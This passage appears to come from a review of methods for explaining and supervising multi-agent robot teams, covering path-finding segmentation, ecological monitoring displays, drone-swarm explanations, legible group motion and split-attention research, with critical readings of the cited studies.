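Teams that work in different ways can even have identical scores. Suppose robots 1 and 2 must do one task together, robots 3 and 4 must do another, and each task is worth 1. Every robot scores ½. The scores stay the same if robot 1 is paired with 3 and robot 2 with 4, or if all four robots work alone on tasks worth ½ each. However clearly the scores were displayed, the operator could not tell from them which of these teams they were supervising.

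*MACIE* (Weinberg, 2025) tries to fill this gap by adding a synergy score for each pair of agents. It first estimates a simpler individual effect, φᵢ, which is how much the result falls when agent i alone switches to the baseline. The pair's synergy is the fall when both agents switch, minus φᵢ and φⱼ. Weinberg interprets a positive score as cooperation and a negative one as interference or redundancy.

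As printed, this formula gets the basic cases backwards. If two robots must both be present for a rescue worth 1, losing either one reduces the value by 1, and so does losing both. The synergy is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, and MACIE's template would describe the partners as interfering with each other. If either robot could do the rescue alone, losing one changes nothing and losing both reduces the value by 1, so two interchangeable robots score +1 and appear to cooperate. Reversing the sign would fix both cases, but the score would still show only that the result depends on having both robots, not what they did together or when.

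MACIE is fast, taking about 35 milliseconds per episode, but Weinberg tried it only on teams of two or three agents in 90 simulated episodes. An operator can still learn something useful from its individual scores. In a hunting game, replacing one of two predators with an agent that moved at random raised the team's result from 0 to 8.33, so the trained agent was getting in the way. The score doesn't show how, but the answer to a "why not" question about a failed capture might.

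*Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Štrupl and colleagues, 2025) describes a score that measures how an agent's action changes what its teammates are likely to do next. In the paper's example, one player steps on a key that opens a lock, and the other becomes more certain to take the path behind it. The score measures certainty by entropy, which is 1 bit when a player is equally likely to choose either of two moves and about 0.47 bits when it chooses one of them 90% of the time. The first player gets credit for the change even if it earns no reward for opening the lock.

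The Hasse diagrams can miss this kind of help because the two players needn't share a task. But a fall in entropy isn't always a sign of help, since a teammate may also become more certain because an agent has blocked all its other routes. The final score also averages an agent's effects over its teammates and over time, so an operator would see that the first player had influenced the team, but not whom it had let through. Reporting the change for each teammate separately, along with when it happened, would be more useful to an operator deciding whether that player can leave the key.

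## How can an operator check that the agents' paths do not conflict?

Before a team of robots sets off, a supervisor may have to confirm that no two of them will collide. Multi-agent path finding is the problem of finding collision-free routes for the whole team. The map is a graph, usually a grid of cells, and each agent has a start and a goal. At every time step, an agent moves to a neighbouring cell or waits. A plan is collision-free if two agents never occupy the same cell at the same step and never swap cells in a single step.

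An operator can't easily tell from one drawing of all the routes whether the paths conflict, because lines that cross on the map look like a collision even if one robot passes the crossing ten steps after the other. A video shows the timing, but Almagor and Lahijanian (2020) point out in *Explainable Multi Agent Path Finding* that a viewer would have to play it very slowly to be sure that no robots collide.

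One remedy is to cut the plan into time segments and draw a separate picture of each. No agent may enter a cell that another agent uses at any point in the same segment. If the lines in a picture never meet, the agents can't collide while following them.

### Counting the pictures for a corridor

Suppose robots A and B start in cells a and b, which both adjoin the left end of a corridor. The corridor is a single row of three cells, c1, c2 and c3. The robots' goals, g and h, both adjoin its right end. In the fastest plan, B follows directly behind A:

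| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | a | c1 | c2 | c3 | g | g |
| Robot B | b | b | c1 | c2 | c3 | h |

The robots are never in the same cell at the same step, but in a single drawing their lines would overlap along the whole corridor. Almagor and Lahijanian's algorithm splits the plan into segments, each with its own picture. It extends a segment until a robot enters a cell that another robot has used in that segment, then starts a new one. B enters c1 at step 2, and A was there at step 1, so the first picture covers steps 0 and 1. B enters c2 at step 3, and A was there at step 2, so the second picture covers only step 2. The same thing happens at c3, so the third picture covers only step 3, and the fourth covers steps 4 and 5.

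Making each segment as long as possible gives the fewest pictures for a given plan. Any other way of splitting the plan ends its first segment no later than this method does, and the same is true of every later segment. The algorithm is also fast, so a designer can add it to any existing planner.

### Short routes against short explanations

The corridor plan needs fewer pictures if B waits longer before going in:

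| B enters the corridor at step | B reaches its goal at step | Pictures needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 4 | 7 | 2 |

In the slowest of these plans, A leaves the corridor before B enters it, so one picture shows A's crossing and the other shows B's. The two crossings can't share a picture because both robots need the same three cells, so their paths would overlap.

Waiting adds more time as the number of robots grows. If ten robots follow each other through a corridor of 20 cells, the plan takes roughly 30 steps and needs roughly 30 pictures. If each robot waits until the one ahead has left the corridor, ten pictures are enough, but the plan takes roughly 200 steps. Some planners save time by sending many robots along shared "highways", but Almagor and Lahijanian note that this is bad for this kind of explanation.

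A more detailed map sometimes removes the conflict. If a corridor is wide enough for two robots but the grid represents it as a single row of cells, a finer grid lets the robots drive side by side. One picture is then enough to show the plan, and neither robot has to wait.

Almagor and Lahijanian measured the trade-off between the number of pictures and plan length on standard test maps with two to eight agents. They conclude that the plan with the fewest pictures is usually not much longer than the shortest plan, but in all 24 cases they report, it saved exactly one picture, and the median increase in length was about 15%. In the worst case, going from two pictures to one lengthened the plan for three agents on a map of small rooms from 46 steps to 76.

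The trade-off was much better in a separate test with three robots that moved continuously. On the finest grid, the number of pictures fell from eight to two while the plan became only 9% longer. On the standard maps, even the shortest plans never needed more than four pictures. For small teams on open maps, it therefore seems sensible to plan for speed and then split the plan into pictures.

### Planning under a limit on the number of pictures

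Larger teams may need so many pictures that the planner has to limit their number from the start, which makes planning much harder. For a fixed number of agents, a collision-free plan can be found in time polynomial in the size of the map, but with a limit on the number of pictures, the problem is NP-hard even for two agents.

Planning with a limit is harder because the planner must track which cells each robot has visited since the current picture began, whereas an ordinary planner tracks only the robots' current positions. Two robots on a 10 × 10 grid have at most 10,000 pairs of positions. But each of the 100 cells may have been visited by the first robot, the second or neither, which multiplies the number of possible situations by up to 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷.

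*MAPS-X* handles robots that move continuously and can't turn or stop instantly. It limits the number of pictures a plan can need, and applies this limit to planners that grow a tree of possible movements for the whole team. The planner counts the pictures needed so far on each branch and rejects any new branch that exceeds the limit. A "lazy" version counts the pictures only after it has found a complete plan and discards the part that breaks the limit.

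Counting early helps when the limit on pictures is tight. In an open space with two car-like robots and a limit of one picture, MAPS-X found a plan within 30 seconds in 90.5% of 200 runs, while the lazy version did so in 7.2%. In a congested space with 100 seconds to plan, MAPS-X succeeded in 85% of runs and the lazy version in none. Tight limits still slow planning. With three robots in a hallway, the average time rose from about 4 seconds with no limit to 29 seconds with a limit of one picture. These tests used only two or three robots because the method searches the combined movements of the whole team.

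For larger teams, *Conflict-Based Search for Explainable Multi-Agent Path Finding* (Kottinger, Almagor and Lahijanian, 2022) adapts conflict-based search, a planner that starts by finding a route for each agent separately. If two agents would collide in a cell, the planner creates two alternatives, one banning the first agent from that cell at that step and the other banning the second. It finds a new route for the banned agent in each alternative and repeats the process until it has a plan without collisions.

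The adapted version also creates alternatives when a plan has no collisions but needs too many pictures. In the fastest corridor plan, the first picture ends because A uses c1 at step 1 and B enters it at step 2. One alternative bans B from c1 at step 2. B then enters at step 3, which reduces the number of pictures from four to three. A similar ban at step 3 reduces it to two.

A planner can take a very long time to find a better plan by adding small delays like these. In one test, four agents had to cross an intersection, and the shortest plan needed two pictures. Using the usual method of finding individual routes, the planner had not found a one-picture plan after 15 minutes. Using a method that prioritized fewer pictures over shorter routes, it found one in 0.05 seconds. But this method must store every cell visited in the current segment, and it nearly always ran out of time on 33 ×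 33 grids.

A simplified planner worked better on large maps. When it plans a route for one agent, it treats every cell that the other agents use during a segment as blocked for the whole segment. It can therefore miss plans that exist, but in practice it succeeded about as often as ordinary conflict-based search and took about as long. For 30 agents on a 33 × 33 grid, it cut the number of pictures from roughly 24 to 6 but made the routes longer.

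### Collisions that the pictures can miss

An operator who checks every picture correctly could still miss a collision. Under the 2020 definition, each segment begins one step after the previous one ends, so the move between them belongs to neither. Suppose one picture ends with two robots facing each other in c2 and c3, and the next begins with their positions swapped. No lines meet in either picture, but the robots have driven through each other. A correct planner would never produce this plan, but the operator is checking for planner errors.

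Starting each picture at the last step of the previous one would expose the swap, but it would also rule out any plan in which a robot enters a cell just as another leaves it, as B does in the fastest corridor plan. Having the software list any swaps between pictures separately would be simpler.

The definition also lets agents disappear when they reach their goals, so the pictures don't show whether a moving robot will hit a parked one. For robots that move continuously, MAPS-X checks whether the drawn lines cross, but robots have width and can collide even when their lines don't cross. Drawing each line as wide as its robot would fix this, and according to the paper, the method extends easily to robots with two-dimensional shapes.

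The pictures also show that some delays are safe. The robots use different cells throughout a segment, so one that falls behind can't hit another during that segment, provided that the others wait for it before starting the next. The fastest corridor plan tolerates almost no delay. If A stopped in the corridor for a single step, B would run into it.

### What people ask about paths

A proof that the agents will not collide is useful only if the operator wants to know that. For *Explainability in Multi-Agent Path/Motion Planning*, Brandao, Mansouri and colleagues (2022) asked experts what they would want a planner to explain. They first interviewed four people in leading roles, three in industry and one professor, for about an hour each. The interviewees' work covered warehouses, mining, construction and computer games.

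The researchers then gave a questionnaire to ten experts, mostly from universities. The experts gave their own explanations of what agents were doing in three example problems and criticised explanations based on simple prototypes. They also suggested additions to a list of questions drawn from the interviews. The researchers stopped recruiting once the answers produced no new kinds of question or explanation.

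The final list has 23 "why" questions in five groups:

| What the question is about | Example |
|---|---|
| The plan | Why did this agent wait here for so long? |
| A measure of quality | Why is this plan not the best one? |
| Repeated behaviour | Why is there always congestion in this area? |
| The algorithm | Why does it take so long to find a path on this map? |
| The design of the system | Why do I need this many agents? |

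Segment pictures answer only one of the 23 questions, namely why a plan is feasible. Brandao and colleagues took that question from earlier research, not from the interviews or questionnaire. The experts' own questions about plans mostly concerned waiting, detours, deadlock and congestion.

Supervisors may still have a use for a proof of safety. The participants mostly build or study planners and may assume that a plan is safe. Someone who must approve the movement of hazardous materials could have different priorities. The study did not include the warehouse engineers and game designers whom the experts named as likely users.

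Still, the interviews suggest the pictures would be of little use in some of these fields. Two of the four interviewees work with planners that allow conflicts in the plan and resolve them while the agents are moving, so no set of pictures can prove such a plan free of collisions. In warehouses, a planner may direct thousands of robots and keep changing their routes, so nobody would have time to inspect a new set of pictures after each change.

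The experts also wanted explanations to work even when the planner doesn't find the best plan, and to offer different levels of detail for different users. They said that congestion often starts with one event, such as a robot blocking a path, which delays a second robot and then a third. An explanation should identify that event and cover all the relevant agents together, rather than one pair at a time. Segment pictures show all the agents together but not what caused a delay.

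Planning for fewer pictures can even create behaviour that is hard to explain. In the two-picture corridor plan, B could safely enter at step 2 but waits until step 4 because waiting makes the plan easier to draw. The pictures don't show this reason, so an operator might reasonably assume that B had to wait for safety.

More recent methods address this kind of question directly. *Flexible, Lifelong, Explainable, and Robust Solutions for Multi-Agent Path Finding Problems* (Bogatarkan, 2025) describes a system that tests what would happen if an agent didn't take its long route. The test may show that the agent would collide with other robots, or that a better route exists. These explanations are contrastive, like those for task allocation described earlier.

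*maPO* (Muppasani, Dey and colleagues, 2026) instead turns a planner's log into a database that records each conflict, which agent had to change its route, and why. One answer from this database is that agent 2 waited one step so that agent 3 could pass. The database can also produce segment pictures, so an operator could check the plan for collisions and then ask about a delay. *OMEGA* (Muppasani, Dey and colleagues, 2026) presents a web tool that shows such answers beside an animated map.

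### Whether people can check the pictures

None of the papers that developed the segment method reports a test in which people used the pictures to look for collisions. The abstract of the journal version, *Temporal segmentation in multi agent path finding with applications to explainability* (Almagor, Kottinger and Lahijanian, 2024), mentions only computational benchmarks. The evidence therefore shows that planners can reduce the number of pictures, but not that fewer pictures make a plan faster or safer to check.

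The claim that paths are easy to check rests largely on research showing that the brain detects crossing lines at an early stage of vision. The papers cite recordings from nerve cells in cats and macaques. These may help explain why one crossing stands out, but they don't show how reliably a person can check 30 long paths. Kottinger and colleagues also cite a survey of experts to support visual explanations, but Brandao and colleagues, some of whom conducted the survey, say it covered planners for a single agent.

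The number of pictures may also be a poor measure of difficulty, because it ignores how crowded each one is. *Explainable Multi-Robot Motion Planning via Segmentation* (Kottinger, Almagor and Lahijanian) gives an example with nine warehouse robots in which the number of pictures falls from seven to two. The second picture covers steps 6 to 38, most of the mission. Because the two pictures are more crowded, they might well take as long to check as the original seven.

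Two recent user studies are relevant but do not answer this question. One of them, *Algorithmic transparency in path planning* (Zou and Borst, 2025), showed 40 non-experts visual displays of how path-planning algorithms search. More detailed displays generally helped participants understand the algorithms correctly and with more confidence, although some caused confusion. However, participants did not check whether several robots would collide.

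In the *maPO* study, 28 computer science students and faculty compared its written answers with raw planner logs. They found the written answers clearer in 159 of 167 comparisons and rated their clarity 4.4 out of 5 on average. The study did not test the segment pictures or whether people understood the answers correctly.

A clear explanation can also be wrong. One sample answer in the paper has agent 3 waiting in cell a0, but the route printed just above it has the agent waiting in b0. The paper also presents readability formulas as a measure of "cognitive load", but these formulas count letters, syllables, words and sentences and don't measure the effort of following several robots.

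A test of the pictures would have to include some faulty plans and record how many collisions people miss and how long they take, compared with people watching a slow video. It should also compare people with software, which can easily check every pair of robots at every step. The program that splits the plan already has to look for shared cells. A human check adds safety only if people catch errors that the software misses, and nobody has measured how often they do.

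## What should a display show while agents are working together?

Pictures drawn before a run can show that a plan is safe, but once the robots set off, the operator has to notice when one falls out of step with the others. The usual display shows each robot in its own window, so the operator has to compare them. *Experiments with an Ecological Interface for Monitoring Tightly-Coordinated Robot Teams* (Kaminka and Elmaliach, 2006) tests whether operators do better when the display shows the relation between the robots.

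Their work builds on ecological interface design, an approach that grew out of safety research on nuclear power plants. In *Ecological Interface Design*, Vicente and Rasmussen (1992) start from the idea that a working system obeys certain constraints. For example, if the water level in a tank is steady, water must be flowing in as fast as it flows out. A fault breaks at least one constraint, so an operator can detect the fault by noticing the break, if the display shows every variable involved. This also works for faults that no designer foresaw, which Vicente and Rasmussen say cause most life-threatening accidents in such systems.

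The display should also let people see a broken constraint instead of having to work it out. Vicente and Rasmussen cite an experiment in which people judged sizes either by eye or by arithmetic. Arithmetic produced more answers that were exactly right, but its answers varied more than ten times as much as the estimates made by eye, because a mistake in reasoning can lead to a very wrong result.

### Drawing a formation as a shape

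Kaminka and Elmaliach's "relation tool" displays each robot as a dot and joins the dots with lines. They tried it on two tasks with AIBO robot dogs.

In the first task, two robots push a light bar across the floor. The operator drives one, and the other tries to keep level with it. Both robots must move at the same speed. If they are 50 centimetres apart and push at 10 and 11 centimetres per second, the bar turns by about 11 degrees in ten seconds, even though neither speed looks wrong by itself. It can be hard to tell from the two camera views whether a push is going well. In the relation tool, the line between the dots is level when the robots keep pace and tilts when they don't.

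In the second task, the operator drives a lead robot while two others follow it in a triangle. The leader's dot stays in a fixed place. Each follower's dot shows its angle to the leader horizontally and its distance from the leader vertically. If a follower lags, its dot moves towards a dashed line at the bottom, which marks the farthest distance at which its sensors can find the leader. If the leader turns too sharply, a follower's dot moves sideways. A dot also grows when its robot begins to lose track of the leader, and grows again when the robot loses the leader completely. The operator can see at a glance whether the triangle is distorted, how badly, and which robot is out of place.

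The robot that appears to be in error may not be the cause. The leader's dot never moves, so every error looks like a follower's, even if the operator turned the leader too fast. In the pushing task, a tilted line shows that the robots' speeds differ but not which robot should change speed.

A camera above the robots would show all this directly, but operators in the field rarely have one. The relation tool therefore reconstructs the robots' relative positions from their own cameras and distance sensors. It averages recent readings to steady the display, which must also slightly delay the first sign of a fault.

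### What the two experiments found

Nineteen people tried the pushing task and 25 the formation task. They were 20 to 30 years old, mostly computer science students, and had never controlled several robots before. Each had about 25 minutes of training and then used every display for the task in random order. They could not see the robots directly.

In the pushing task, Kaminka and Elmaliach compared the two camera views, the relation tool, and both together. They measured 20 times a second how far the robots strayed from a level line. The robots strayed significantly less when operators used the relation tool alone than when they used the cameras alone, and adding the cameras to the tool made the results slightly worse. The tool was enough because the task consisted entirely of coordination. The two robots only had to keep pace with each other, wherever the bar went, so the cameras gave operators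 no other useful information.

According to the paper's summary, the tool shortened completion times in both tasks, but people finished the pushing task fastest with only the cameras. The researchers think these operators didn't know how their partner was doing and just pushed as fast as they could.

For driving in formation, the baseline was a view from all three robots' cameras. One alternative added the relation tool to these views, and the other combined the tool with the lead robot's camera only. The main measure was how often a follower briefly lost track of the leader. The table compares the best display on each course with the baseline:

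| Course | Best display | Losses of the leader | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | Relation tool and lead camera | Fewer (p ≈ 0.011) | Shorter (p ≈ 0.015) |
| One obstacle | Relation tool and lead camera | Fewer (p ≈ 0.04) | Shorter (p ≈ 0.02) |
| Gap between two obstacles | Relation tool and all three cameras | Fewer (p ≈ 0.014) | No significant difference (p ≈ 0.48) |

Operators needed a camera in this task because the triangle doesn't show the room. Three robots can keep a perfect formation while heading straight for a wall. Kaminka and Elmaliach didn't test the relation tool by itself here, so the need for a camera is inferred from the task, not from a result. They believe operators on the hardest course used the followers' cameras to watch obstacles that the leader had already passed.

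The statistics are weaker than they look because the tests are one-tailed, meaning they check for a difference in only one direction. An ordinary two-tailed test would double the p-values, and the difference in losses on the course with one obstacle would no longer be significant. On the two easier courses, the best display added the relation tool to the baseline but also removed two cameras, so some of the benefit may have come from having less to look at. The result for the hardest course is more convincing because the added tool was the only change.

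The tool also made operators more consistent. On the open floor, the paper gives the standard deviation in the number of losses as 319 with three cameras, 33 with the tool added and 7 with the tool and one camera. The first figure can't be right if the other results are, because with a spread that large, a p-value of 0.011 would require a difference of more than 150 losses, and the averages were all below 120. The figures may be variances, in which case the standard deviations are about 18, 6 and 3. The spread shrinks either way, and for an operator who supervises robots every day, avoiding very bad runs may matter more than a slightly better average.

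### Choosing which relations to show

A formation is easy to draw because its constraint is already a shape. The rescue team's constraints are about order instead. Two robots must reach the victim before either can start, and the obstacle must be removed before anyone can fight the fire. In a later review, also titled *Ecological Interface Design*, Bennett and Flach (2019) report that such displays have greatly improved performance where physical laws set the constraints, as in process control. Researchers have mostly ignored work that depends on people's intentions. A joint plan has elements of both, because battery life limits where a robot can go but the choice of partner is a decision. It is therefore uncertain whether the results for formations apply to a team that divides up tasks.

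One display does apply the approach to a joint plan. Fuchs, Borst and colleagues (2014), in *An Ecological Approach to the Supervisory Control of UAV Swarms*, started from a control station that showed only one drone's future route at a time. Their version draws the routes of all four drones on one map and shades the ground that the team's sensors will cover. A drone has enough battery to return to base from a white waypoint but not from a yellow one, and it can't reach a red one. An unreachable waypoint also leaves a hole in the shading, so the operator can see how one drone's weak battery reduces the team's coverage. Another drone can often close the hole by flying higher, where its sensors cover more ground.

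Ten people used this display to survey a town in five scenarios, most of which involved unexpected battery or wind problems. They generally noticed a problem from the colours and found a solution using the shading. They rated the predicted coverage and the colours of the waypoints and routes as the most useful of 11 elements, and found most of the others of little use. Fuchs and colleagues conclude that operators understood the system better, but nobody used the old display for comparison, so it is unclear how much the picture of the joint plan contributed to their success.

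Operators can miss a constraint that the display leaves out. In a test of a similar display, *Ecological Interface for Collaboration of Multiple UAVs in Remote Areas* (2016), participants let drones get too close to each other and lose communication. The paper attributes this to the display not showing endurance and safe separation. The same display became cluttered with large numbers of drones, so a designer can't simply add every relation that might matter.

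### When several agents explain themselves at once

Showing a relation doesn't explain why an agent changed its behaviour. An agent can report its reasons, but an operator may be unable to follow several agents reporting at once. In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021) studied this problem using simulated search missions with four drones. In a first round, 26 students watched recordings of an early design, and 83% could not understand or check all the events that happened at once.

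The researchers then tried four changes:

- *Information clustering* puts the drone's reasons and the video frames behind its decision in one box.
- *Uncertainty prioritization* shows this box only when the drone isn't confident, and otherwise just colours the border of the drone's status panel.
- *Event-action pairs* put a short label next to the drone on the map, such as that it has detected mist and is flying lower and slower.
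- *Failure avoidance* uses blinking text and a blinking icon when a drone needs a person to take control.

They tested the new design on 78 crowd workers with no drone experience and seven people with drone experience. Each crowd worker watched one of five videos lasting about 90 seconds, while the experienced group watched all five. Each video stopped after a drone explained itself, and the viewers described what was happening. This is a version of a standard test of situation awareness, which covers what people notice, understand and expect to happen next.

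In two of the videos shown to crowd workers, one drone correctly reported a person while another reported mist that wasn't there. Of the workers who saw short explanations, 64% knew about both events and the drones' responses, compared with 48% of those who saw detailed ones. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that detailed explanations reduced awareness and that displays should give only what the operator needs for an immediate decision.

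This is plausible, but the numbers don't establish it. The two groups watched different videos, and the paper reports no significance test. The 78 workers were spread over five videos, and even if they had been split evenly between these two, a gap of 16 percentage points could easily have arisen by chance.

The evidence that people accept wrong explanations is more worrying. In one video, a drone mistook an object for a person and began to follow it, and five of the seven experts believed the drone. Crowd workers answered 23% of the questions about this mission correctly, compared with 62.5% for a mission in which a single drone was right about mist. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang say that the explanations made people more inclined to believe a mistaken drone. But they had no group without explanations, so people might have trusted the drones just as much without them.

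Checking an explanation also takes attention. When one drone reported an event, more than 80% of the crowd workers looked at its video or said they wanted to, but when two drones did so in the videos with false mist, only about 20% looked at both drones' videos. Hiding details when a drone's confidence is high could make this worse, because the drone can still be wrong. In the video with short explanations, the design left out the details about the mist because the drone's confidence was high, and only two of the seven experts spotted the error.

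Each of these explanations gives an event, one drone's response and the reason for it. But when a drone leaves the search to follow somebody, the operator also needs to know which drone will search the rest of its area. One crowd worker ignored whether the mist was real and instead checked that drones with crossing flight paths were at different heights. Another complained that each drone was doing something different and that everything happened too fast to follow. A short explanation of how the drones' actions fitted together might have helped both workers more than reducing the detail about each drone, but the study didn't include one.

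### Permanent displays and alerts

An alert can bring an urgent problem to the operator's attention. When a drone in the same study had a mechanical failure and sent a blinking request for help, six of the seven experts noticed it and said they would have taken control. The drone had detected its own failure, though, and the video lasted only 90 seconds. An operator who sees several such messages an hour, some of them unnecessary, may react differently.

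An alert also needs a rule for when to appear. The helicopter experiments described earlier showed that a rule based only on how well the agents' apparent plans agree must either miss some failures or raise false alarms. A permanent display needs no such rule because it always shows the state of the team and leaves the operator to judge. This also makes it suitable for faults that nobody foresaw, but it only works if the operator is looking at it.

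The relation tool combines the two by keeping the triangle on the screen and enlarging the dot of a robot that is losing the leader. The operator can notice a developing problem without constantly studying the shape. This seems a sensible default for small teams, though Kaminka and Elmaliach didn't test the growing dots separately, so it is unknown how much the dots help.

For a team like the rescue robots, a permanent display might show which robots are partners, who is waiting for whom and which task is blocked. An alert could appear when a wait lasts much longer than usual. The display could hide the reasons for the wait until the operator asks, as long as it makes clear that the robot is waiting for a partner and hasn't broken down.

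### Larger groups and recent studies

With hundreds of agents, drawing each one becomes a problem. *Human collective visualization transparency* (2020) compared a display of every individual with an abstract display of whole groups. Participants supervised four groups of 200 simulated agents, and each group had to choose the best of several options. The people and the groups together performed better with the abstract display, and participants with different abilities achieved more similar results. According to the paper, determining which display people understood better would require further measures. An abstract display can also hide a single errant agent in its group's average, a drawback this task may not have revealed.

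Three recent studies provide some newer evidence, although none of them isolates the effect of showing relations between agents:

- *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025) had people guide a robot swarm from a tablet during a search and mark hazards that the swarm didn't know about. Situation awareness, measured objectively, influenced how well they did the task. This supports designing for awareness, but the results come from one interface.
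- *HORUS* (2025) compares two groups of ten people, each person looking for five hidden tags with two robots. One group had a mixed-reality display with a map built by both robots and could send the robots to chosen points. The other could only drive them remotely. The groups had different controls as well as different displays, so this design can't show what the display alone contributes.
- *FleetScape* (2026) gave pilots a three-dimensional model of the site in mixed reality and had them supervise 5, 10 and 15 drones inspecting buildings. The study varied the size of the fleet and not the display.

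The FleetScape results suggest that awareness should not be a display's only goal. Pilots' average score for noticing the mission's progress rose from 0.65 with five drones to 0.74 with ten and 0.80 with 15. But the number of inspections per drone fell slightly between five and ten drones and more sharply between ten and 15. Pilots with 15 drones could apparently follow the mission well while making less use of each drone. Whether they also had to work harder has to be measured separately.

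### Recognising coordination from movement alone

A person who works among robots may have no screen to look at. Researchers call a robot's motion legible if an observer can infer the robot's goal from part of the movement. *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (2026) contrasts this with predictable motion, which matches what the observer expects. For example, a robot heading for the left of two doors might veer left early to make its choice obvious, even if people expect it to drive straight ahead at first.

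Capelli, Santos and Sabattini (2024), in *Toward the Legibility of Multi-robot Systems*, extended the idea to groups. Their definition requires an observer to recognise both where a group is going and its coordination objective, meaning how its robots move in relation to each other. They tested three objectives:

- *Consensus*, or gathering at one point. Each robot moves towards its neighbours. If xᵢ is robot i's position and κ is a constant that sets the speed, its velocity is κ Σ (xⱼ − xᵢ), summed over its neighbours j.
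- *Formation*, or holding a shape. The sum is similar, but each term is multiplied by (d − δ)/d, where d is the distance between the two robots and δ is the distance they should keep. Robots that should be 2 metres apart pull together at 3 metres, where the factor is ⅓, and push apart at 1 metre, where it is −1.
- *Coverage*, or spreading out to watch an area. Each robot is responsible for the points that are closer to it than to any other robot, and moves to the centre of that region, with important places counting for more.

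Twenty-one students and researchers from an engineering department stood among groups of 5 or 15 robots in virtual reality. They first watched an example of each objective and then had to identify both the destination and the objective as quickly as possible. They got the destination right in 123 of 126 trials (98%). The objective was harder:

| Objective | Correct answers | Average time with 5 robots | Average time with 15 robots |
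|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 37 of 42 (88%) | 8.2 s | 7.3 s |
| Coverage | 28 of 42 (67%) | 11.1 s | 14.0 s |
| Formation | 21 of 42 (50%) | 19.8 s | 12.4 s |

The times are for correct answers only. The paper prints 18 correct answers for coverage, but its totals show the figure should be 28. Overall, participants were right 68% of the time, compared with 33% expected from guessing. They did better with 15 robots (79%) than with 5 (57%), so in this case more robots made the group easier to understand.

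A formation was harder to recognise than its definite shape might suggest, because the robots took time to get into position and participants saw them from a standing person's eye level. A pentagon on the floor is hard to make out from that height, though it would have been obvious from above. The relation tool draws the shape from the robots' measured positions, so the operator's viewpoint doesn't matter.

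Capelli and colleagues conclude that multi-robot systems can be legible, but their test was fairly easy in some respects. Participants only had to choose among three objectives they had just seen, and the researchers had left out a fourth behaviour, a moving version of coverage, because it looked too much like consensus in preliminary tests. The robots always behaved as intended, so the study doesn't show whether people would notice if coordination failed. An observer who correctly identifies a working formation half the time would probably be slow to notice one breaking up.

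The study also didn't compare movement with explicit signals such as lights, labels or a screen, and Capelli and colleagues suggest using movement alongside them. Readable motion is probably most useful for showing people nearby where a group is heading, which participants almost always identified correctly. A remote operator can read a label that shows which robots are in formation and which one has dropped out, so they have much less need to infer this from the robots' movement.

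## How much mental work does it take to follow a team, and do explanations reduce it?

An operator can follow a team accurately and still find it exhausting. Workload is a task's demand on a person's limited mental and physical capacity. People often respond to a harder task by trying harder, so their workload can rise for some time before they make mistakes. Two displays can therefore lead to equally good answers even though one takes much more effort. The difference would matter on a long shift, or when an emergency takes up the operator's remaining capacity.

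### Why separate views should be hard work

Suppose the rescue team's operator has a separate timeline for each robot and wants to know whether the aerial robot will have to wait at the victim. The operator finds the rescue on the aerial robot's timeline, remembers the arrival time, finds the rescue on ground robot 2's timeline and compares the two arrival times. An operator who forgets the first arrival time has to look it up again. A joint timeline could show the wait without this comparison.

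Educational psychologists study a similar problem called the split-attention effect. People tend to learn less when a text is separate from the diagram it describes than when it is inside the diagram. According to Cammeraat, Rop and de Koning (2020), in *The influence of spatial distance and signaling on the split-attention effect*, the usual explanation is that learners have to search for matching parts and keep one in mind while looking for the other, which leaves less capacity for understanding the material.

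There is good evidence that integrated designs, which place text next to or inside the diagram it explains, improve learning. *Spatial Contiguity and Spatial Split-Attention Effects in Multimedia Learning Environments* (Cenkci and Schroeder, 2018) combined 58 comparisons covering 2,426 people and found an improvement of about 0.63 standard deviations. The effect doesn't always appear, though. Cammeraat and colleagues had 107 students study a text about car brakes that was either 10 or 410 pixels from its diagram, and the distance affected neither their test scores nor the effort they reported. In a second experiment, putting the text inside the diagram didn't help either, although the same materials had produced the effect in earlier research.

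The evidence for the explanation is weaker. Schroeder and Cenkci (2020), in *Do Measures of Cognitive Load Explain the Spatial Split-Attention Principle*, reviewed 41 comparisons and found that measures of mental load largely did not support it. They suggest that integrated designs may instead help people put their effort into connecting the information. If this also holds for robot teams, an operator with a joint display might understand the team better while working just as hard.

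Drawing on research on cockpits and other control displays, Wickens and Carswell (1995) recommend in *The Proximity Compatibility Principle* that displays put information close together when people need it for the same task. Designers can do this with position or with a shared feature such as colour. Under the same principle, separate displays should work better when people don't need to combine information, as Carswell (1988) had stated earlier in *Graphical Information Processing*. An operator who only wants one robot's battery level may find it faster in that robot's own window than in a picture of the whole team.

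*Performance Benefits of Spatially Distributed Versus Stacked Information on Integration Tasks* (Jang and Schunn, 2012) describes an experiment by Kroft and Wickens (2002) that fits this prediction. Pilots answered questions faster and more accurately when a display merged its sources of information, but only if the question required combining those sources.

In an experiment by Jang and Schunn, students used 20 pages of temperatures and snow depths to work out how many deer would survive in five regions. Some students had all the pages on a wall, while others had them in a binder and saw one at a time. The binder group took 16.8 minutes on average and the wall group 10.6, with no significant difference in accuracy. When each page instead contained arithmetic problems unrelated to the other pages, both groups took 8.3 minutes. In a second experiment with the deer task, the binder group averaged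 14.7 minutes and the wall group 10.

The binder group also went back to the rules more often, 13.3 times on average against 3.8. Jang and Schunn suspect that people try to memorise information when it is harder to look up again, and that this takes time and may push out other things they need to remember.

This suggests that operators of a robot team would find switching between windows harder than looking at them side by side. It doesn't show how much more a joint view would help, since the wall group still had to combine the pages themselves. The pages also stayed the same while people read them. A robot's window keeps changing, so the operator's memory of it may be out of date by the time they have checked the next one. Separate views could therefore be harder to use with live teams than these experiments suggest.

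### How many relations there are to follow

A team of N agents has N(N − 1)/2 pairs, which is 6 pairs for 4 agents, 36 for 9 and 4,950 for 100. An operator who sees each agent in a separate view may have to compare any of these pairs to find out whether the two agents depend on each other.

Most pairs may not matter. In the four-robot mission described earlier, robots 1 and 2 rescued the victim, 2 and 3 removed the obstacle, and 3 and 4 checked the stairs, so only three of the six pairs shared a task. A joint display can show those three directly, but someone comparing separate logs has to consider all six to find them.

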